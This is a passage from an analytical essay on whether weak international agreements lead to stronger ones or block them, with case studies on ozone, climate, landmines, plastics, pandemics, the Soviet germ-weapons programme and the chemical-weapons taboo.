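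Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found mixed effects in 2005, using data on government repression from 1976 to 1999. They described a "paradox of empty promises", in which many governments ratified treaties for show and some became more repressive afterwards, but the treaties also helped make human rights a legitimate cause everywhere. Countries whose citizens had more ties to international campaign groups tended to improve, which fits Simmons's view that treaties work through people inside a country. Comparing members with non-members could miss some of the benefit, because campaigners can appeal to a worldwide standard even where their own government has not ratified.

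The political scientist Christopher Fariss challenged the data in 2014. Researchers usually rate countries using the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss argued that these monitors had come to look harder for abuses, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. Suppose a government commits 100 abuses in one year and monitors report 40 per cent of them. Twenty years later it commits 60, and monitors report 80 per cent. Reported abuses rise from 40 to 48, although actual abuses have fallen from 100 to 60.

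Fariss built a statistical model that combines the ratings with records of events such as mass killings, which researchers can revise as new evidence appears. The model lets the standard behind the annual ratings become stricter over time. On the corrected scores, respect for human rights had improved, and countries that ratified the UN Convention against Torture had better records than those that did not, reversing the earlier result. The correction relies on a judgement that the event records have stayed more consistent than the annual reports.

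However, Chilton and Posner warn that features of the data can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that human rights treaties helped. They compare Fariss's scores with ratifications of the torture convention between 1950 and 2010. Two things that both increase for decades will tend to be associated even if neither affects the other. Respect for human rights may have improved because of democracy, wealth or the end of the Cold War, while governments ratified treaties for their own reasons.

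Studies of the torture convention have also reached different conclusions. One found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that signing made torture more likely. Hoffman's team thought authoritarian governments might sign for an immediate political advantage, which would help explain why the early results could look better than the later ones.

Fariss's work weakens the evidence of harm more than it strengthens the evidence of benefit. If ratings fell partly because monitors raised their standards, some of the governments that seemed to get worse after ratifying may not have. The same doubt applies to part of the meta-analysis's most damaging result, because one of the harms it linked to the Convention on the Rights of the Child was a lower rating based on Amnesty International's reports. Stricter monitoring of repression would not explain the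 increase in child labour, though selection still might.

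## Whether a weak treaty leads to a stronger one or blocks it

A treaty that changes nothing by itself could still help or harm by making a better one more or less likely. Studies of a treaty's direct results leave out this effect, but it is the main point on which supporters and opponents of weak treaties disagree. Supporters expect a weak treaty to lead to a stronger one, while opponents expect it to stop governments from trying.

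How much a weak treaty has to block before it is worth refusing depends on how much good it does in the meantime. In the earlier example, a weak treaty cut emissions from 100 to 90 and a strong one cut them to 70. Holding out for the strong one, with a chance p of success after four years, gave average emissions of 100 − 18p over the decade. That assumed that states that signed the weak treaty would never get the strong one. If they still have a chance q of getting it after four years, signing gives an average of 90 − 12q. Holding out is then better only if

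q < (18p − 10) / 12

If holding out has a 70 per cent chance of producing a strong treaty, it is better than signing a weak one only if signing would cut that chance to below about 22 per cent. But if the weak treaty does nothing and emissions stay at 100, signing is worse whenever it reduces the chance at all.

The table compares five sets of negotiations.

| Subject | What states signed or refused | What pressure remained | What followed |
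|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Signed a convention without cuts in 1985 | A target date for more talks, and alarming new science | Binding cuts in 1987, later a phase-out |
| Climate | Six states blocked a weak deal in 2009 | Yearly talks and public disappointment | Most of the deal in 2010, the Paris Agreement in 2015 |
| Landmines | Agreed modest limits in 1996 | Campaigners and governments that wanted a ban | A ban in 1997, without the largest military powers |
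| Plastics | Refused a weak draft in 2025 | About 100 countries that want to address production | No treaty by December 2026 |
| Pandemics | Adopted an agreement without a crucial annex in 2025 | A deadline for the annex | A missed deadline and a new one in 2027 |

### The ozone treaties

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries restricted CFCs in sprays and wanted other states to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its companies little because they had capacity to spare.

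Governments could not agree on controls for CFCs, so in March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but required no cuts. They also asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to organise talks on a protocol, aiming to adopt one in 1987. The Montreal Protocol, adopted that year, required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years.

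Much else had changed in those two and a half years. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. The discovery alarmed the public, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies also expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones.

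The protocol's trade rules then made staying outside costly. Parties agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop buying products containing CFCs from those countries. A country that hoped to profit by making CFCs while others cut back would have lost many of its customers.

These pressures might have produced a protocol even without the Vienna Convention. The convention probably saved time, because governments already had a target date and an organisation to run the talks. Even a year saved mattered, since CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. There is little sign that the convention did the harm opponents of weak treaties predict. Governments adopted it alongside a plan for further talks, so nobody could easily claim that it had solved the problem.

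The Montreal Protocol is a better example of a weak treaty that became strong. Its original target of halving CFC use would still have let ozone-destroying chlorine build up in the atmosphere. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Two years later they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers, and the decision binds every party. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but a government that resists knows the others could outvote it.

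### From Copenhagen to Paris

Before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009, one European delegation argued that an open failure would increase the pressure on governments, while a cosmetic deal would relieve it. The summit was a poor test of this idea because it produced both a weak deal and a public failure.

The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of the Copenhagen Accord on the last evening of the conference. The Accord recognised the aim of keeping warming below 2 degrees Celsius and invited countries to list their own targets. Rich countries accepted a goal of raising $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. When the text reached the full conference, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela refused to adopt it. Some objected that a small group had written it in private, and Tuvalu, a low-lying island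 state, considered it far too weak. Because there was no consensus, the conference only "took note" of the Accord.

Later agreements kept most of the Copenhagen Accord's content. In Cancún a year later, governments adopted the 2-degree aim and the finance goal as formal decisions, over Bolivia's objection, and recognised the targets that countries had chosen. In Durban in 2011, they set a 2015 deadline for negotiating a new agreement that would cover all countries. They met it with the Paris Agreement, which kept the self-chosen targets and added the five-year cycle of new plans.

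Supporters of weak deals can argue that the Accord was a trial run for Paris. People who favour open failure can answer that the embarrassment of Copenhagen pushed governments to do better, and that a deal everyone had applauded might have ended efforts to reach a stronger one. The supporters have somewhat better evidence, since the negotiators in Paris kept the Accord's central idea of letting countries choose their own targets. But that idea may also have prevented a stronger treaty, because the largest emitters had little reason to accept negotiated limits like those in the Kyoto Protocol once they knew they could set their own.

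A stronger agreement probably had little chance in 2009. Neither China nor the US Senate was ready to accept binding international cuts, and six states could not have changed that by blocking the Accord. Other events also made the Paris Agreement easier to reach. In November 2014 the United States and China announced their targets together, and solar power had become much cheaper since Copenhagen.

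### How much the Paris Agreement caused

The Paris Agreement is failing to meet its own goals. Governments set out to keep warming well below 2 degrees and to try for 1.5. UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the world will exceed 1.5 degrees, at least temporarily, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Warming by 2100 is now estimated at 2.8 degrees under current policies and 2.6 degrees if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Those pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but UNEP's most ambitious remaining path, in which warming passes 1.5 degrees and then returns to it, needs a cut of 45 per cent.

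The outlook was worse when governments adopted the agreement, with UN projections of roughly 3 to 3.5 degrees. Emissions have also grown more slowly since then, averaging 0.8 per cent a year since 2016 compared with 1.7 per cent from 1990 to 2015, according to Carbon Brief. If the earlier rate had continued from 2016, emissions in 2025 would have been roughly 8 per cent higher, at about 63 billion tonnes instead of 58.4 billion.

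Crediting Paris with that whole difference would repeat the mistake of assuming that an earlier trend would have continued without a treaty. China's economy was slowing anyway, and the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted growth everywhere. Solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris, according to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The summary also cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but policies can do so whether or not a treaty prompted them.

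The dispute is therefore about why governments adopted those policies. Supporters argue that the agreement's common goal and five-year cycle encouraged national laws and gave investors a reason to expect more of them. Sceptics reply that Germany was subsidising solar power and China was building solar panel factories long before 2015, and that governments would have kept buying cheap panels anyway to save money and import less fuel. The five-year cycle has worked only in part, since about a third of countries had not submitted new pledges by the time of UNEP's report.

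Researchers still disagree about whether Kyoto reduced emissions, and Paris is harder to study because almost every country joined. Paris probably contributed to the improved outlook, since it at least kept governments returning to the subject, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### The refusal in Antalya

Governments faced a choice much like Copenhagen's in November 2026, at the annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. The hosts proposed a closing statement, the Antalya Pact. It was not a treaty, and the Paris Agreement would remain in force whether or not countries adopted the pact. According to Global Issues' *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and other countries rejected the pact after its drafters removed wording on the transition away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers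 had opposed stronger commitments. These were the first UN climate talks since Copenhagen that failed to adopt a final agreement, according to Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026).

By refusing, these countries also gave up the pact's aim of tripling the money that helps poor countries adapt to climate change, though it had no clear starting figure or plan for delivery. They also gave up a target for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy people use by 2035. Global Issues reports that more than 90 countries did back a separate initiative on electrification. The countries that refused also avoided endorsing a vast expansion of carbon capture, which critics feared would prolong the use of fossil fuels.

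Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, published by the campaign group Third World Network, blame the European Union for the pact's collapse. They write that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its flaws. They also dispute the European claim that 130 countries wanted a plan to move away from fossil fuels, and count more than 100 developing countries that did not support one.

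The governments that refuse a weak deal don't always lose the most when it fails. European countries could do without the pact with little harm to themselves, but poor countries lost a promise of money, however vague. Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026) reports that some people nevertheless saw hope in the collapse. Their case depends on whether later conferences restore the stronger wording, which nobody can know two weeks after the talks ended.

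### The landmine agreements

In May 1996 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed a protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines without prohibiting them. For example, mines had to be detectable, and those scattered from aircraft had to destroy themselves after a time. The limits were modest because every state had to agree to them, including those that used mines most, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Governments that wanted to ban landmines still pursued a ban despite this consensus rule.

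Five months later, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states at a conference in Ottawa. He ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries did so, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have since finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The mine-clearance charity MAG says the ban also inspired the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions.

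The 1996 protocol did not block the ban. Campaigners had wanted a complete prohibition for years, and the protocol had so many exceptions that they had no reason to stop. It may even have helped by showing governments that supported a ban that the consensus talks would not produce one. But those governments would probably have learned the same thing if the talks had ended without a protocol.

The 1996 protocol is still useful because it covers states that refused the ban. China, Russia and the United States never joined the Ottawa treaty, but all three are parties to the protocol. For them, the realistic alternative to weak limits was no treaty limits on these mines.

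That benefit has become more important since Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the ban because of the threat from Russia. Poland was the last to leave, in February 2026. The treaty still has 162 members, but one of them, Ukraine, says it has suspended the treaty while the war lasts. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this. Finland now plans to acquire one million mines (Overton, 2026, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*). All five countries that withdrew remain parties to the weaker 1996 protocol, which still restrains them.

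Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. This worldwide figure includes people hurt by countries that never joined the ban, so it cannot show that the ban has failed. Members have also kept clearing land. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 mines destroyed.

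### The plastics talks

In 2022 governments began negotiating a treaty to end plastic pollution and gave themselves two years. They missed the deadline in Busan, South Korea, at the end of 2024, and met again in Geneva in August 2025. Near the end, the chair offered a draft with no limits on plastic production. Many states and campaign groups said they would rather leave with nothing, while oil-producing states thought parts of the draft went too far. The talks ended without a treaty.

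The case for refusing a weak treaty rests on the growth of production. Suppose the world makes 100 units of plastic a year and 10 per cent, or 10 units, ends up as pollution. If production doubles and nothing else changes, pollution rises to 20 units. A treaty on waste that cuts the polluting share to 8 per cent would reduce this to 16. A treaty that held production at 120 units, without improving waste collection, would reduce it to 12.

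On these figures, the waste treaty would fail even to stop pollution from rising, but it would still be better than no treaty. Opponents of a weak draft therefore have to show that signing it would make limits on production less likely. They can plausibly argue that producers could point to the treaty as proof that governments had dealt with plastic, and that any oil producer could veto a later limit if the parties could change the treaty only by consensus.

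Governments that oppose limits on plastic production argue that better waste collection is worth having now. The United States supports measures on waste and reuse but, like Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, opposes such limits. Manufacturers warn that limits would raise costs and could have unintended effects. The largest producers might also stay out of a treaty with strict limits, and their factories could then supply the countries that had cut back.

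The talks have since continued under a new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano. They have largely moved into private meetings, and some people who want a strong treaty complain that they cannot take part, according to Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*. Cordano has written a guide for negotiators with possible wording for each article. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported on 5 December 2026 that one option would exclude production, or production limits, from the treaty's scope. Delegates are due to discuss the guide the following week, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

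So far, refusing the Geneva draft has not brought a better text. Juan Carlos Monterrey, who negotiated for Panama, worries that the guide "takes us further from a treaty", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Cordano replied that everybody has to be able to accept the result, and in October he thought a deal was possible in March, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). About 100 countries still want the treaty to address production, so the refusal has at least preserved that demand. But if the eventual treaty resembled the Geneva draft, the world would have lost more than a year and a half of better waste management without getting a stronger treaty.

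### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, without its annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. States cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and it will then enter into force only after 60 of them ratify it.

The agreement would oblige its parties to plan for preventing and detecting outbreaks, protect health workers and encourage the transfer of technology on terms both sides accept. During a pandemic, companies that take part in the sharing system would aim to give WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce, at least half of that as a donation. WHO would gain no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Many of the duties let governments decide what suits their own laws and budgets, so the agreement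 would be fairly shallow even if every state joined.

Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex. They now aim to have it ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and would get fair access to the products that companies develop from them.

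African governments insist that neither half of this bargain can go ahead without the other. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that they have proposed that countries or regions keep control of their samples and data. Manufacturers would get access only after agreeing to terms with the country or region and signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits. Speaking for the African group in November 2026, Algeria rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience".

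WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the usual case for a first step when he told negotiators that they needed a system that works and that they can strengthen with experience, not a perfect one. But a country that shares its samples first gives up much of its bargaining power, because companies then have what they need to make a vaccine. For such a country, a weak annex might never lead to a stronger one, even if the text allowed for later improvement.

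Delay also reduces the annex's expected benefit, though only modestly if it is short. If the annex would otherwise operate for 20 years and the risk of a pandemic stays the same, waiting a year loses a twentieth of that benefit. An annex that was about 5 per cent more useful would make up for the loss. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, and for a single year they may be right. Their position becomes harder to defend if each missed deadline leads to another, and one of the agreement's architects has already warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

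### What separates a first step from a dead end

The two quickest successes followed weak texts that governments had accepted. Binding ozone cuts came 30 months after the Vienna Convention, and the landmine ban came 19 months after the weak protocol. By contrast, Paris came six years after states blocked the Copenhagen Accord, and the plastics talks have produced no treaty in the sixteen months since Geneva. This does not prove that accepting weak texts works better, because governments are more likely to refuse a draft when the subject is expensive and their interests are far apart, and strong treaties on those subjects also take longest.

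It seems to matter more whether the governments that want a stronger treaty can get one without the consent of those that don't. In the ozone talks, they could threaten to outvote a reluctant party. In the landmine talks, they left the consensus forum and wrote their own treaty. Climate negotiators have to win over Saudi Arabia every year, and members of the UN Forum on Forests could not make binding rules however many of them agreed.

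Leaving the forum works best when countries benefit from acting without the others. Clearing minefields, for example, protects a country's own people whether or not Russia does the same. But a country that stops making plastic may import it instead, unless it also restricts trade with countries outside the agreement, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. The roughly 100 countries that want to address plastic production could leave the UN talks and restrict trade in the same way, but they would have to give up some cheap imports, and so far they have stayed.

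Falling costs and new evidence can change reluctant governments' minds. Negotiators can't count on either, but they can arrange to meet again soon and to review the limits when the facts change. The Montreal Protocol's parties were able to act on new science within three years because the treaty required regular reviews. Still, the ozone talks had almost every advantage, including a small industry with substitutes on the way, so it is impossible to say how much the reviews or the voting rule contributed.

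A government deciding whether to accept a weak draft should therefore consider what the text would let the parties do later and what they would give up by signing. A plastics treaty that began with waste but let a majority add limits on production could be a reasonable first step. If the treaty excluded production from its scope, the parties would have to reopen the scope before they could discuss a limit, and the oil producers could cite the exclusion against them.

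## What happens when a party secretly breaks a treaty

Dodge's main objection to arms control is that it can restrain only one side. This is most dangerous when the breach is secret, because the parties that comply do not know they are falling behind. How much of the violator's lead is due to the treaty depends on what each side would have done without it.

The first row of the table is the earlier example, in which two rivals agree to a limit of 60 missiles each, and the other rows change its assumptions.

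| Situation | Without a treaty (honest side, violator) | With a treaty (honest side, violator) | Lead the treaty adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side would have armed | 100, 100 | 60, 100 | 40 |
| The honest side had already disarmed | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0 |
| The treaty also tempts the violator to build more | 0, 100 | 0, 130 | 30 |
| The violator has to build less in order to hide it | 100, 100 | 60, 70 | 10 |

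Dodge assumes the case in the first row. The argument is weaker in the second, where the violator's lead is larger but would have existed anyway. A lead that rivals discover within a year is also much less useful than one that stays hidden for twenty.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The most serious case of secret cheating on an arms treaty probably involved the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Britain's original draft would also have banned research and provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they settled the final text.

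The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention, its leaders approved a huge expansion. Scientists began genetically engineering microbes to resist antibiotics or get past vaccines. The programme had 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that could start making thousands of tons of agents within a year if war approached. It involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, though its stockpiles still held older, unmodified strains. Its aircraft could not have reached any part of the mainland United States except Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets must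 have been in Europe and China.

Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 as a civilian front. Slides on the Leitenberg and Zilinskas history from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describe layers of cover stories. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, and a second story was that it studied defences against germ attack. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 people had clearance for the offensive work, though one senior scientist thought anybody could have guessed its purpose.

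In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, a 1994 study in *Science*, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Animals had died further along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

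The United States protested several times about Sverdlovsk, and from 1984 it accused the Soviet Union in annual reports of breaking the convention. According to CISSM's slides, Soviet replies included claims that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. Here the treaty did protect the violator somewhat, because Soviet diplomats could present an accusation of cheating as an attack on arms control.

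Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his information showed that the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated.

Kremlin papers that the journalist David Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had germ weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. In May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between then and July 1991 when Western leaders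 and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister to end the programme. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed.

### The admission and the failed inspections

In January 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he banned the work by decree. British and American officials doubted that the work had stopped. In September they persuaded Russia to accept visits to any non-military biological site, aiming to gain access to the military sites later.

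*The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) gives an inspector's account of these visits and of an earlier round in January 1991. During the first round, the hosts at one institute cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At another, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In 1993 and 1994 the teams returned to the institute with the plague laboratories and visited three new sites. At all three they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for equipment to fill weapons.

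Russia demanded visits to Western sites in return and argued over the rules for future inspections. It never opened its military laboratories, and the process ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three of those laboratories were still closed to foreigners, and he could not say whether the programme had ever completely stopped.

### Whether the convention made things worse

President Richard Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and Britain had already given up its own. The Soviet Union would therefore have had a large lead in the early 1970s even without a treaty.

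The convention may have made it harder for the United States to restart its germ weapons programme, but the country had other reasons not to. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon wanted to convince poorer countries that germ weapons had little military use, because such weapons could give them a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons. Restarting the American programme would have undermined that message.

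The Soviet expansion is harder to separate from the treaty. Moscow opposed a separate ban on germ weapons until 1971, the same year it approved the expansion. Soviet leaders may have hoped that the treaty would keep the Americans disarmed while the Soviet Union pulled ahead, as in the table's third row. But the Americans had already stopped, and Soviet scientists were lobbying for the programme partly to get money for molecular genetics. The chance to pull ahead and the scientists' wish for funding would both have existed without a treaty, so the convention probably added little to the size of the programme.

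From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about weapons research. After Nixon announced the end of the US biological weapons programme, a double agent told the Soviets that it was secretly continuing. Bangor Daily News (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that this "may have led to" the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In his 2014 testimony, however, Leitenberg concluded that the operation did not affect the Soviet decision to break the convention. Both could be true if the false reports influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not its decision to break the convention. A treaty with inspections would have given the United States a way to show that it had stopped.

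The Soviet Union also hid its programme long before the convention gave it a legal reason to. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, cites a 1963 American intelligence estimate that found no mass production plant for germ weapons, when no treaty yet prohibited making them. The civilian front came later, and the convention probably encouraged it. The convention also gave false reassurance. Leitenberg recalls that most arms control specialists thought it had ended the danger of germ warfare. That probably made Western governments slower to look for a Soviet programme, though they had not been good at finding it before.

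The convention became more useful once the breach was exposed. Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow comply with it, whereas without a treaty they would have been objecting to a legal weapon. The US Senate also made aid for dismantling Soviet weapons conditional on progress towards complying with arms control agreements. Neither the demands nor the aid condition would have achieved much without Pasechnik, because the convention had no inspectors to find what he revealed.

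The prospect of a chemical weapons treaty had also put pressure on the Soviet Union. According to CISSM's slides, in November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying its germ weapons because it expected such a treaty to bring inspectors to Soviet sites. It planned to continue the research, and the military delayed the destruction until about 1989. The germ-weapons convention deserves a little credit for this pressure, because it had committed its parties to keep negotiating a chemical weapons ban.

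The convention's effect on other states is much less clear. By the end of the 1980s, half a dozen or more had decided to develop germ weapons, so the convention did not stop the spread. But nobody knows how many would have done so without it. These states were probably not copying the Soviet Union, because few people outside it knew how extensively it was violating the convention.

The convention therefore probably left the world slightly better off than no treaty would have, but only if the Soviet Union would have expanded its programme anyway. A treaty with strong inspections would have been better still, but it was not possible in 1972 because the Soviet Union refused to consider on-site inspection until 1986.

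### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals often refuse inspections that could catch secret cheating, even when they have no plan to cheat, because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to look for. What they see may also show a rival where and how to attack.

In their model, one state can work secretly on a new weapon while another watches. The watching state rewards compliance and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. The first state will comply if

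δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded, and S is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheat gains by getting the weapon instead of being caught and punished, k is the cost of the work, and δ reduces the value of anything that comes a period later. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

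Suppose the reward is worth 20, the gain from the weapon is 100, the work costs 1 and δ is 0.95. If secret work has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the other side needs about a 39 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to about 93 per cent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer inspection.

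A state can also safely allow only so much inspection, because the inspecting state may learn enough that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the inspected state can safely allow inspections that detect at most 60 per cent of cheating, the first deal in this example is possible and the second is not. If the limit is 30 per cent, neither is possible.

Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 shows how inspections can go wrong. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that both hid Iraq's weapons programmes and managed his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still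 had something to hide, and that belief contributed to the invasion of 2003.

The problem is smaller when states can check compliance from outside. Between the world wars, governments accepted limits on battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They reached no similar agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. Japan still concealed most of its violations of the battleship limits from the United States, but the British Admiralty expected spies to notice any large excess, which would have kept any lead gained by cheating secretly fairly small.

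Negotiators can also design inspections that reveal less. The United States and the Soviet Union first considered letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but both came to see this as too risky. For the treaty they signed in 1987, the United States proposed a sensor outside a missile factory. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

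Such a sensor would be hard to design for germ weapons, because a plant that makes vaccines may have the same equipment as one that makes weapons. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that enough access would eventually make cheating certain to be discovered. This is more plausible for missiles than for germ weapons, because the difference between legal and illegal germ research may lie in what the scientists intend to do with the results.

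Companies also have secrets to protect. When Russian inspectors visited two Pfizer sites in 1994, the company was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. Kelly writes that the drug industry's anger helped lead the United States to reject a draft protocol in 2001 that would have added verification to the convention. Rissanen (2002) reports in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* that the United States tried to end the negotiations at the end of that year, less than two hours before a conference was due to close.

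The convention still has no inspectors. Dando and Whitby (2025) consider the last two decades wasted and think that strengthening the convention will probably require declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

### How a broken ban on gas may have helped later ones

The chemical weapons treaties began with an open failure. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from cylinders. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium explains that this got round the wording of the ban, because cylinders are not projectiles. The breach was obvious, and within months Britain and France gave up their own restraint and used gas too. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept its germ-weapons program secret for well over a decade.

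Governments nevertheless tried again with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. Several countries reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so for them the protocol was only a promise not to use such weapons first. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned possession of chemical weapons and set up inspections, and its members have now destroyed all the stocks they declared.

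In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price (1995) argues that the failed declaration of 1899 was part of the reason people came to see gas as uniquely illegitimate when they accepted so many other new weapons. Governments had condemned gas shells before armies got used to them, so when gas appeared in the First World War it was already a forbidden weapon. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* similarly says that gas caused controversy even when armies used it only against soldiers, while people objected to other weapons mainly when the victims were civilians, the wounded or the shipwrecked.

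The rival explanation is that armies avoided gas because using it first risked retaliation and often brought little advantage. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks and expected retaliation. Gas can also blow back on the troops who release it, and masks protect a prepared enemy. The best evidence for this view is that armies did use gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it, as Italy did in Ethiopia in the 1930s.

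Fear of retaliation only partly explains why these powers did not use gas, since they bombed one another's cities even though they expected to be bombed in return. It also doesn't explain why the United States did not use gas against Japanese island garrisons in 1945, when Japan could have done little to retaliate. The taboo and deterrence probably reinforced each other. A government that thinks gas is shameful needs less deterring, and years without gas warfare make using gas seem more shocking.

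It is less certain that the taboo needed the 1899 declaration. The historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT News (2013) that people have considered poison a dishonourable weapon since ancient times, and the suffering of the First World War might have led to a ban in the 1920s anyway. The Hague conference also placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, yet bombing from the air became routine, so an early ban that fails is evidently not enough to create a taboo. The gas ban may have helped because people already disliked poison and armies could manage without gas.

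The declaration also did little harm. Allied troops may have been less prepared at Ypres because they trusted the ban, though a new weapon would probably have surprised them anyway. The declaration could therefore have been better than no treaty if it contributed even slightly to the Geneva Protocol.

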